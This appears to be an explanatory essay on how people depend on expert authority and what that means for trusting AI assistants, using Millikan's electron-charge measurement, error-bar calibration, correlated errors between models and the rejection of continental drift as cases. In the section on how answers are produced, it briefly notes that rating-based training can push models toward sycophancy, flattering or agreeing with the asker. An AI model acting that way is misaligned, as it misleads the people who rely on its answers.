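# Expert authority, its record of error, and what that implies for trusting AI systems as information sources

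## Why people rely on experts, and where an AI assistant's answers come from

A person or institution has expert authority on a subject when others accept what they say about it without checking the reasons. Doctors have it on drugs, weather services on storms, and physicists on quarks. Deference means believing something because a better-placed source says so, and educated adults acquired most of their beliefs about the world this way. Authorities have sometimes been wrong for decades. Many people now also take their questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer using a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Much of that writing comes from the same experts and institutions. The record of expert error therefore bears on how far people should trust AI assistants, but whether it should raise or lower that trust is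 less obvious than it looks.

### Why nobody can check most of what they believe

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins by listing several personal beliefs: smoking causes lung cancer, the car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and an irregular heartbeat is of a particular named type. Hardwig had evidence for none of them. One person could conceivably gather the evidence for any one belief but not for all of them, because there are too many beliefs and much of the evidence makes sense only to people with years of training. Even training would not always help. Hardwig accepted relativity physics but had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

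Hardwig thinks such beliefs are not irrational, and the argument depends on how evidence is defined. Evidence for a claim is anything that counts toward establishing its truth, including sound arguments as well as facts. A cardiologist may have evidence about a patient's heartbeat, while the patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons. The patient's reasons concern the cardiologist's training and competence, and learning that the cardiologist has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim about the heart. A chain of appeals to experts can be long, but it has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

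One could object that a competent doctor's word is evidence because it makes the diagnosis more probable. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that this depends on how evidence is defined, and falls back on the weaker claim that the layperson's reasons depend logically on the expert's. Even the weaker claim implies that if the expert at the source of the chain has bad reasons, nobody who relies on them can repair those reasons by trusting more carefully.

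The natural remedy is to read up and judge for oneself. Hardwig's reply is that a talented person can escape dependence on any given expert but not on all of them, and that anyone who tried would end up with "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Asking other doctors about a doctor only lengthens the chain. A layperson can raise a good objection, but it takes an expert to tell whether the objection is good. Hardwig does allow exceptions. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, who is lying or covering for colleagues, or who has given in to pressure from others in the field. Where the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief if possible. (Philosophers have since proposed more detailed rules for choosing whom to believe.)

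Experts also depend on other experts. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 observations of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more on roughly a third of the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or the community knows them but no single member does. In practice, a hundred specialists who agree may all be relying on the same few measurements, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate checks.

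Hardwig defines experts as people who have carried out sustained and systematic inquiry and who are "less likely to be mistaken and likely to be less mistaken" than others on their subject, though they can still be wrong. Hardwig adds that the inquiry must be effective for settling the question. This condition is important, but a layperson is badly placed to judge whether a field meets it. Researchers can work hard for thirty years with an instrument or a study design that cannot give the right answer, and their field will look like any other to outsiders.

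### Evidence, consensus and official position

"Experts say" can refer to the evidence, the consensus or an official position, and people often confuse the three. The evidence is the observations and arguments that bear on whether a claim is true. The consensus is the view that nearly all qualified specialists hold. An official position is what an institution, such as a health ministry or a professional society, has formally adopted.

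American institutions disagreed over the childhood vaccine schedule in early 2026. After the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, changed its schedule, 29 states and Washington, D.C. announced that they would no longer fully follow it, according to KFF, a US health policy research organisation. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies sued. A federal judge then temporarily blocked the changes and suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the vaccine advisory committee. The judge considered whether officials had followed the proper procedures and did not assess the merits of the recommendations, so the official position moved back without any new finding about vaccines.

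Many Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll reported by KFF, 67% were confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies were giving the public trustworthy information, but only 43% were confident that the agencies' leaders were.

The pediatricians' academy is also an institution, and its guidance is an official position that indicates the consensus only so far as it reflects what pediatricians think. To learn the consensus, somebody has to survey the specialists or read a large part of their literature, whereas official positions are published on web pages. People can easily mistake these positions for the consensus, and a program trained on web pages may well repeat the mistake. The difference matters for working out what caused an error. If the evidence itself misled everyone, only better evidence will help. If specialists were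 slow to accept good evidence, a careful outsider might have found the right answer first. If an agency was slow to accept what its own specialists thought, asking them would have been enough to find the right answer.

### How an assistant produces an answer

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) take up Hardwig's point and ask what could justify the same kind of dependence on AI systems. Hardwig's formula fits an assistant badly because the patient trusts the cardiologist for having done the inquiry, which an assistant usually hasn't. Marchal and colleagues hold that a system's outputs can be justified even if it doesn't understand the truth, provided it tracks the truth reliably. On that view, trust has to rest on the system's record. An answer comes about in three steps, which give some idea of where that record will be poor.

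1. **Training on text.** Developers assemble an enormous collection of writing and have the model predict, again and again, the next fragment of a passage. After each round the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. Information about the world ends up stored in those numbers, with no shelf of original documents behind them. The procedure scores the match with the text, so a false sentence that recurs in ten thousand documents shapes the parameters just as a true one would. The collection also ends somewhere. The date after which the model has seen no text is its training cutoff.

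2. **Training on ratings.** A model fresh from the first step continues text and is not yet much good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then have it generate answers of its own for people or other models to score. Further training makes the high-scoring sorts of answer more likely. Automated judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, which lets developers train on questions that no program can simply mark right or wrong. In either case the score measures what the rater approves of.

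3. **Retrieval.** When a question comes in, software may search the web or a database and place the passages it finds in the model's input beside the question. The model then generates an answer from those passages and from its parameters together. This is how an assistant can report something that happened after its cutoff. The practice is spreading: OpenAI reported in 2026 that search usage in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year.

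This process can produce a false answer in two ways. Suppose that for thirty years every chemistry handbook has given the boiling point of some solvent as 84 °C, because the original sample was impure, and that the true figure is 81 °C. An assistant trained on the handbooks answers 84 °C. This is an inherited error, in which the assistant accurately repeats a mistake in its sources. Now suppose the handbooks correctly give 81 °C for that solvent and 84 °C for another with a similar name. The assistant confuses the two and answers 84 °C. This is a transmission error, in which the assistant introduces a mistake that was not in its sources.

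The user reads "84" in both cases and cannot tell the two errors apart. Checking a handbook exposes the transmission error at once but appears to confirm the inherited one, which only a new measurement would reveal. A second assistant might catch the confused names, but it would be unlikely to catch the error from the impure sample because it learned from the same handbooks.

Inherited errors enter mainly at the first step, with the training text. Ratings can entrench them, since a chemist scoring the answers who learned 84 as a student will mark 81 as a mistake. Retrieval may repeat an inherited error by returning an old handbook, or correct it by returning last month's correction. Transmission errors can enter at any step. During training, the model can confuse details that the text rarely mentions. Raters who favour agreeable answers push the model toward sycophancy, which means agreeing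 with or flattering the person asking. The model can also misread a retrieved passage, or leave out the "not" or the "in adults only" that made it true.

Some cases fall between the two. If three thousand old pages give a figure of 84 and forty newer ones give 81, an assistant that answers 84 agrees with most of its sources but is wrong according to the best of them. Any field whose experts have recently changed their minds will have many outdated pages still in print.

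### How many people ask

OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). People often use such products to look things up. In surveys across several countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 24% of respondents used AI weekly to get information, up from 11% a year earlier, making it the most common use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. It also found that 42% used them to search for information and 24% used them daily.

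These figures leave out people who see AI answers without asking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 77% of US adults came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Fewer people get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% do so at least sometimes and 65% never do.

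People have deferred to experts most strongly on health, where a wrong answer can do harm. In February and March, KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, compared with 80% who had consulted a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. Regular use is growing quickly. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share depends on how the question is asked. Pew found 20% in February when it asked about "medical advice". A few months later, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* offered eight specific reasons and found 34%, including 25% who wanted to find the cause of their symptoms.

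KFF found that 65% of people who had used AI for health gave, as a major or minor reason, that they felt the information was as reliable as a health care provider's. Among people who had used it for physical health, 69% trusted it to be reliable about health, compared with 18% of those who had not. Good experiences may have built that trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it. About four in ten of the physical health users did not follow up with a doctor. KFF also found that 56% of all adults, and 69% of monthly users, were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. If Hardwig is right, most of them can do this only when the falsehood is fairly obvious.

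### Two opposite inferences

One can cite experts' past errors to argue either that an AI which repeats experts deserves little trust or that AI should be trusted instead of them. A little arithmetic shows how the two arguments differ.

Let *s* be the share of questions on which the expert sources are right, and *t* the share of those on which the assistant passes the right answer on intact. Let *u* be the share of the remaining questions, where the sources are wrong, on which the assistant gets the right answer anyway. The assistant is then right on *st* + (1 − *s*)*u* of all questions. A person who followed the sources without ever misreading them would be right on *s*. The assistant does better only if

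(1 − *s*)*u* > *s*(1 − *t*),

that is, if it corrects more inherited errors than it adds transmission errors. Take some invented numbers. With sources right 95% of the time and transmission 97% faithful, the assistant loses 2.85 answers in every hundred. The sources are wrong on only five, so it would have to get more than 57% of those right to come out ahead. Real people misread their sources too, which makes the comparison kinder to the assistant than this.

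The distrustful inference treats *u* as close to zero. Even if that is correct, it implies only that the assistant is at most as reliable as the experts. It does not follow that the assistant deserves little trust unless the experts themselves deserve little, and Hardwig argues that they are usually still a better guide than one's own opinion.

The inference in favour of AI requires a high *u*, which is hard to achieve for a system that learned from the experts' own texts and from raters who may share their beliefs. It is still possible if the right answer was already in print, in papers that most specialists dismissed, because a system trained on all of the literature might weigh them better. The assistant might also be able to work out the answer itself. But if the correction depended on a new measurement or trial, the assistant could not have found it by reading existing work. Historians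 could estimate how often expert errors have been of each kind by studying episodes such as the rejection of continental drift, where they can date both the evidence and the change of mind.

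## How measurements of the electron's charge followed an earlier error

Published records show both when physicists changed their minds about the electron's charge and how large their error was. Every electron carries the same amount of electric charge, which physicists write as *e*. In 1913 Robert Millikan, at the University of Chicago, published a value of 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu (electrostatic units, then a common unit of charge). The modern value is 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu. Physicists used the low figure for about twenty years. Richard Feynman later made the episode famous as an example of scientists fooling themselves, but the published numbers support only part of his account.

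### From a falling drop to a charge

Millikan sprayed fine drops of oil into the air between two horizontal metal plates and watched one drop at a time through a small telescope. With the voltage off, a drop quickly reaches a steady falling speed *v*₁, at which the drag of the air equals the drop's weight. Stokes's law gives the drag on a slow sphere as 6πη*rv*, where *r* is the radius and η the viscosity of the air, its resistance to flow. The drops were too small to measure directly, so Millikan worked out the radius from the speed:

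(4/3)π*r*³(ρ − σ)*g* = 6πη*rv*₁, which gives *r* = 3√(η*v*₁ / 2(ρ − σ)*g*)

Here ρ and σ are the densities of oil and air, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Millikan then switched on an electric field *E*, which pulled a drop with charge *q* upward at a steady speed *v*₂. The electric force now had to match the weight and the drag together:

*qE* = 6πη*r*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

Viscosity appears in this equation directly and again through *r*, which varies as the square root of viscosity. The charge therefore varies as η × η^½, or η^(3/2). A viscosity 0.4% too low gives a charge about 0.6% too low, since 0.996^(3/2) = 0.994.

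A drop may carry several electrons' worth of charge, but drops gained and lost charge in jumps, and the totals were always whole-number multiples of one smallest amount, *e*. Millikan also had to correct Stokes's law, because drops this small fall partly through the gaps between air molecules. To do so, he timed drops of different sizes at different air pressures and extrapolated to air with no gaps.

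Averaging over the 58 drops in Millikan's main series reduced errors that varied from drop to drop, such as slips in timing, but it could not reveal an error in the viscosity of air, because every calculation used the same value.

Millikan knew how much his value for the charge depended on the viscosity of air. His 1917 book, *The electron, its isolation and measurement*, lists five determinations of the viscosity by five different methods, made between 1886 and 1913. All lay within one part in a thousand of their mean, 0.00018240 in the units of the time. A colleague, Harrington, then obtained 0.00018226, and Millikan gave this result more weight than "all the other work of the past fifty years in this field". The modern value of the charge implies that the correct viscosity was about 0.00018300. Harrington's value was therefore too low, and so were all five older values, by 0.2% to 0.4%,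 although they agreed with one another.

By 1916 Millikan had repeated the whole experiment with better plates and a better clock. The new drop measurements raised the result slightly, Harrington's value for the viscosity of air lowered it by the same amount, and the answer was again 4.774. Harrington had worked in the same laboratory, on an improved version of an apparatus that Millikan had helped to design, so the agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked.

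Millikan put the total uncertainty at about one part in a thousand, or 0.005, and the gap of 0.029 is about six times that. The multiple depends on which published error is used. The American Physical Society (APS) gives the 1913 error as 0.2%, which makes the gap three times the stated error. *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the 1917 error as 0.002, which makes the gap more than fourteen times the stated error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, even a gap of three times the stated error should occur only about once in 370 measurements.

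Some of Millikan's precision may have come from selecting drops. Millikan wrote that the 58 drops were all those studied over 60 consecutive days. Jeng writes in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the notebooks contain others, a few of which Millikan discarded because their charges were too far from the expected value. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin concluded that the omissions hardly changed *e* but made its uncertainty look smaller. David Goodstein, who also studied the notebooks, thought Millikan had left out only incomplete runs. The missing drops don't explain the 0.6% error on either account.

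### How X-rays exposed the fault

The correction came from a method that did not involve air. As NIST explains, chemists could measure the Faraday constant *F*, the charge needed to deposit one mole of a substance such as silver from solution. A mole contains *N* atoms, so *F* = *Ne* and *e* = *F*/*N*. Physicists could find *N* from a crystal's density, its molecular weight and the spacing of its atoms, which they measured with X-rays. In the 1930s this method gave a value for *e* of 4.8021 ± 0.0009.

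Physicists did not accept the higher value at once. Erik Bäcklin had already obtained 4.793 using X-rays in 1928. Raymond Birge, who compiled the standard review of physical constants in 1929, judged that including Bäcklin's figure would make the average "suspiciously high" and left it out. He then averaged Millikan's value with another X-ray result that agreed with it, and recommended 4.770.

DavePhD, a contributor to the Skeptics Stack Exchange forum, quotes a 1935 review that describes how much authority Millikan's value for the electron's charge had in 1929. Physicists were adjusting it for tiny differences between electrical units, though the value itself was later found to be 0.6% off. By 1935 the reviewer saw two rival values more than seven parts in a thousand apart. Later in the decade, physicists traced most of the gap to the viscosity of air used in Millikan's calculation. NIST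 reports that one of his students had made "a rather subtle experimental error" in measuring it. When physicists recalculated Millikan's own data with a better viscosity, the result agreed with the value from X-ray measurements.

Until about 1928, nobody could have found the right value by reading more carefully, because the viscosity papers all agreed on figures that were too low. For several years after that, the better evidence was in print, and an outsider might have weighed it more fairly than Birge did.

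### Whether later values crept upward

Feynman told the story, without giving a source, in a 1974 address at Caltech. He said each measurement of the electron's charge after Millikan's was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at the right number. By his account, researchers who got a value well above Millikan's "thought something must be wrong" and looked for a reason to discard it, while those who got a value close to Millikan's did not look so hard.

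SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values its author could find. The table below leaves out the reviews and Millikan's repeat and converts the rest to Millikan's units.

| Year | Measurement | Value | Stated error | Distance from 4.803, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drop | 4.774 | 0.009 | 3 |
| 1928 | Wadlund, X-ray | 4.774 | 0.007 | 4 |
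| 1929 | Bäcklin, X-ray | 4.793 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| 1931 | Bearden, X-ray | 4.806 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin, X-ray | 4.805 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 1935 | Bearden, X-ray | 4.804 | 0.0005 | 0.7 |
| 1935 | Söderman, X-ray | 4.806 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 1936 | Kellström, new air viscosity | 4.818 | 0.011 | 1.3 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg, oil drop | 4.752 | 0.008 | 6 |
| 1937 | von Friesen, electron diffraction | 4.796 | 0.005 | 1.4 |

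The list has no new measurement for a decade after Millikan's repeat, and then the values jump to the modern level within three years rather than climbing slowly. Only Bäcklin's first result falls between the old and modern values, and its error bar includes the modern one. Several later results are too high, which one would not expect if experimenters were moving cautiously away from 4.774.

There is better evidence for Feynman's explanation than for the trend it was meant to explain. Wadlund's X-ray value matched Millikan's to the last digit, although other physicists using X-rays soon got about 4.805. The match could be luck, but it is also what we would expect if a researcher stopped looking for mistakes after reaching the accepted number. Birge did treat a high result as suspect because it was high, though he was reviewing measurements rather than making them. The list is incomplete,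 and it cannot include results that researchers talked themselves out of publishing.

The speed of light is a better example of what Feynman had in mind. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* follows the measurements from 1935, when a team completing Albert Michelson's last experiment reported 299,774 km/s. Other researchers using a different technique then obtained 299,771 twice and 299,776 once, and in 1942 Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4. Wartime radar engineers noticed that their distances were more accurate when they used a higher speed. From 1947, new methods gave about 299,793, which was above Birge's value by about four times his stated error.

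In 1957, Birge found that eight earlier results, from six investigators using four methods, agreed twice as well as their error estimates implied they should. His explanation was that a precise experiment begins with many faults, and the investigator looks for them only until the result is close to the accepted value.

Jeng describes a cruder case involving the electron's g-factor, which relates the electron's magnetism to its spin and is roughly 2. The American physicist Barnett first measured values of 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing that Einstein and de Haas had found 1.02, he repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

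One remedy is to keep the answer hidden from the people analysing the data. Jeng recounts how a group led by the physicist Fairbank measured charges of almost exactly one third of *e* on small metal spheres, as expected if free quarks were present. The group then added a secret random number to the raw data and subtracted it only after finishing every correction. The resulting charges were 0.19 and 0.25 of *e*, which fitted no major theory.

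### How often error bars are too small

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, asked whether Millikan's overconfidence was typical. They compared published values of several physical constants, and their error bars, with the best modern values. If physicists judged their uncertainty well, error bars of one standard deviation would contain the true value about 68% of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff also used a "surprise index", the share of cases that miss by more than 2.3 standard deviations, which should be about 2%.

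The error bars were generally too small. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light did not include the modern value, even though reviewers who recommend a value are supposed to allow for every source of error, including those the experimenters missed. The draft reports similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron. In SciPython's list, the electron charge recommended in 1951 was only 0.02% too low, but that was 14 times its stated error.

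Henrion and Fischhoff found one exception, which Jeng describes. Laboratories compared the ohm as defined in theory with the ohm that the US standards bureau maintained. The experimenters knew that the ratio should be exactly one if everyone had calibrated properly, and their results were too close together. The chance of the results clustering so tightly was only 1 in 200.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, ran a much larger test on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, comparing pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If errors followed a bell curve, the two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined stated error in fewer than one in a million pairs. They differed by that much in 7.8% of pairs for physical constants, 2.4% for particle physics and 2.0% for medical research.

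The highest rate, 12%, came from comparisons in which laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. These laboratories could not have been copying anyone, so error bars can be far too small even without the behaviour Feynman described. Published particle physics has a lower rate, perhaps because the work is better, but perhaps also because physicists can see earlier results. Readers therefore need to know how researchers came to agree before they can take reassurance from close agreement.

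### Whether AI models know when they are guessing

Physicists express doubt with an error bar. An AI assistant can express it by giving a probability or by declining to answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. A test called AA-Omniscience, run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures a simpler relative of calibration by asking factual questions and letting models decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

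hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The name is misleading because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, 12 wrong, and declines 8. Its rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another gets 40 right, 3 wrong, and declines 57, for a rate of 5%. The first guesses much more often, but 87% of its answers are correct, and it answers correctly twice as often as the second.

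The rates that Artificial Analysis reported for leading models in October and November 2026 ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a wide spread suggests that large language models are not inevitably overconfident. How developers train a model to handle doubt probably matters a great deal.

So some AI models share the physicists' overconfidence, though the cause seems different. A model that guesses has too little information about an obscure fact, whereas Millikan had a great deal of information, one piece of which was wrong. Teaching a model to decline to answer when unsure helps with obscure facts but would not help with an inherited error like Millikan's, which a test written in 1925 would have marked as correct.

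### What agreement between models is worth

A user who doubts one assistant can ask another, but this helps less if their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. The average was 60%, against the 33% expected if models picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% expected by chance.

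Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern has held, today's more accurate models are even less useful as checks on one another.

Part of this may have innocent explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so careful humans would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. And where the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked as sharing an error, which could be one reason accurate models appear more alike. I doubt these effects explain a gap as large as 60% against 33%, but Kim and colleagues' comparison with random picking can't show whether they do.

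A standard formula turns correlation into an effective number of independent sources. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent sources would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

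Five models with *r* = 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models, compared with about 3.6 if *r* were 0.1. When *r* is 0.6, adding more models hardly helps, because the count can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7. Millikan's measurements had the same problem in an extreme form. The viscosity error affected every drop, so measuring another thousand would not have reduced it.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues report is a rate of agreement on questions that both models got wrong, and it can't easily be converted into the *r* in this formula. A third part of their study comes closer to measuring *r*. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, at which five models count as 1.4 independent ones. That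 is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because any oddity in the human ratings shows up as an error in every model at once. The formula is also only a rough guide for factual questions, because it applies to averages of numbers.

A second opinion is more useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the sources already consulted. As a rough guide, with *r* = 0.6, going from five models to ten raises the effective number from 1.5 to 1.6. Adding instead one source that is as accurate as a single model but makes unrelated errors raises it to about 2.5. The same reasoning supports funding research programmes that do not share methods.

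## The rejection of continental drift

Continental drift is the slow movement of continents across the Earth's surface. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, began arguing for it in 1912. Most geologists rejected the idea in the 1920s, and most American geologists still did until about 1966, when opinion changed within a year or so. Geologists had much of the right evidence from the start, whereas physicists had nothing in print until 1928 that could have corrected Millikan's value for the electron's charge. Drift is therefore a fairer test of whether a careful reader could have done better than the experts.

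### Wegener's case

Others had noticed before Wegener that Africa and South America look as if they fit together. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. In 1910 the American geologist Frank Taylor proposed that continents had moved by hundreds of kilometres. Wegener's theory required them to have moved by thousands, as O'Hara (2018) points out, and he collected far more evidence in a book that went through four editions between 1915 and 1929.

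The two coasts matched in geology and fossils as well as in outline. South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica share a distinctive sequence of sediments, the Gondwana series, and Wegener showed how closely the South African and Brazilian layers agreed. Africa and South America also shared many fossil plants and animals from the Paleozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, but far fewer from after the Cretaceous period. Wegener even cited the distribution of living earthworms, which could not easily have crossed an ocean.

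Traces of ancient glaciers were further evidence for drift. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left rubble in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered a large part of the southern hemisphere while rocks of the same age in the north show a tropical climate there. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how scholars have explained the episode, calls this combination absurd. If the southern continents had formed a single mass near the South Pole, one ice cap would account for all the rubble.

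Some of Wegener's evidence was bad. Danish expeditions had measured Greenland's longitude, and their figures seemed to show it moving west. Continents move a few centimetres a year, so Greenland would have shifted by a few metres in a century, too little for the surveyors of the time to detect. Wegener also thought that Europe and North America did not finish separating until the Quaternary, the most recent geological period, which would have required speeds of more than a metre a year.

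The fossils could be explained without moving continents, and many geologists believed that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess argued that they sank because the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and parts of its surface collapsed as it wrinkled like a drying apple. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, lists three findings that had undermined this theory by the early twentieth century. The folds of the Alps and Appalachians implied far more shortening than cooling could produce. Radioactive elements in rocks supplied heat that the theory had left out. Gravity measurements indicated that continents float on denser material, a balance called isostasy, so a continent-sized block could hardly sink to the ocean floor. Wegener accepted both the ancient connections between continents and isostasy, but rejected the assumption that continents stay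 in place.

### The missing force

The weakest part of Wegener's theory was its explanation of what moved the continents. He thought continents plough through the ocean floor, and suggested that tidal drag and a pull away from the poles caused by the Earth's rotation might drive them. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak and concluded that drift was physically impossible.

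A rough calculation for the pull away from the poles gives an idea of the gap. A floating continent stands higher than the ocean floor, so its centre of mass lies some height *h* above the centre of the material it displaces. Because the Earth is slightly flattened, weight and buoyancy then act in very slightly different directions. This leaves a sideways force toward the equator:

force / weight ≈ 0.0053 × (*h*/*R*) × sin 2φ

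Here *R* is the Earth's radius, φ is the latitude, and 0.0053 is the fraction by which gravity at the poles exceeds gravity at the equator. At a latitude of 45°, where the force is greatest, and with *h* at 2.5 km, the force is about two millionths of the continent's weight. If all the force on a block 3,000 km long acted on its front edge, the pressure there would be less than two atmospheres, while granite withstands more than a thousand.

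Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to push continents through the solid ocean floor. But Jeffreys's calculation refuted only Wegener's explanation of what moved them. A geologist could reject that explanation and still conclude from the fossils and glacial deposits that the continents had moved.

Supporters of drift were already looking for other causes. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the layer beneath them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern theory in the late 1920s. He proposed that radioactive heat makes rock move slowly in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust. In his account, the rock rises beneath the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways, carrying the continents with it, and sinks at the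 deep ocean trenches.

Critics objected that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes replied, following Wegener, that a material can be rigid against a sudden shock and still flow under a steady load. Pitch, for example, shatters under a hammer but flows over years. Scandinavia offered some direct evidence, because it has been rising since its ice sheet melted, and the rock underneath must be flowing for the land to rise. But this showed only vertical movement, and nobody could yet observe a convection current.

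Oreskes disputes the usual textbook explanation that geologists rejected drift for lack of a mechanism. She calls it false because scientists debated mechanisms in detail and many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause. I think "false" is a little strong, since a mechanism that nobody could test was worth less than a demonstrated one. But once the theory of a shrinking Earth was in doubt, drift's opponents had no accepted mechanism for mountains either, and geologists still believed that mountains had risen. Krill, a Norwegian geology professor, quotes a 1929 description of mountain-building forces as "one of the great mysteries of science" in his self-published history, *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011).

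### How geologists divided

In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. Historians often treat it as the moment American opinion hardened, but *American Intransigence* (2007), an article by the historian Newman first published in 1995, argues that the meeting mattered much less than the volume of papers published in 1928. The volume's best-known line comes from the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin, who said that to believe Wegener, geologists must "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

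In 1932 two prominent American geologists, Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert, offered another explanation for the fossils: narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama had risen between the continents and later subsided. Oreskes calls this "patently ad hoc", because the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain. American geologists still widely accepted their explanation.

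Europeans were more receptive, but nationality was only a rough guide, since Jeffreys was British and Daly was American. Drift had its most natural audience in the southern continents. Lumen Learning's online geology course *Developing the Theory* describes the evidence there as "patent" to field geologists. The South African Alexander du Toit published a comparison of South American and African geology in 1927 and a much larger synthesis, *Our Wandering Continents*, in 1937. The book had little effect in North America. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science education group NCSE, notes that few North American geologists did research in the southern hemisphere, so drift answered questions they weren't studying. A count of expert opinions in 1937 would have been more informative if it had separated the geologists who had seen the southern evidence from those who hadn't.

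Pellegrini cites a 1978 survey by Nitecki and colleagues in which 22% of American geologists had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% had by 1977. The early figure depends on geologists' memories, and some may have dated their acceptance too early. If it is roughly correct, a sizeable minority dissented, which matters for whether the rejection of drift was ever a true consensus in the philosopher Peter Vickers's sense. For other countries, historians have to judge mainly from what geologists published.

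### From old lava to the sea floor

The revival of drift in the 1950s began with magnetism. When lava cools, its minerals keep a weak magnetisation in the direction of the Earth's field. The field is level at the equator and vertical at the poles, and averaged over time its tilt *I* follows the latitude λ:

tan *I* = 2 tan λ

Rock with a magnetic tilt of 49° formed near latitude 30°, wherever it is now. From such measurements, Patrick Blackett's group in London concluded that India had moved 7,000 km north in 80 million years, almost 9 cm a year.

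Keith Runcorn, who led a rival British group, at first thought the pole had wandered while the continents stayed still. In that case, rocks from every continent should trace the same path for the pole. Runcorn's group measured North American rocks and got a path that differed consistently from the European one. The difference would disappear if the two continents had once lain side by side, and Runcorn came to accept that they had moved.

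Most geologists did not accept the magnetic evidence for continental drift, partly because few of them understood the method. They also had some reason for caution. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, recalls in *The Zebra Pattern* that he could change the magnetic direction of his samples by up to 90° just by banging them on a table. Researchers later learned to remove the unstable part of the magnetisation before measuring.

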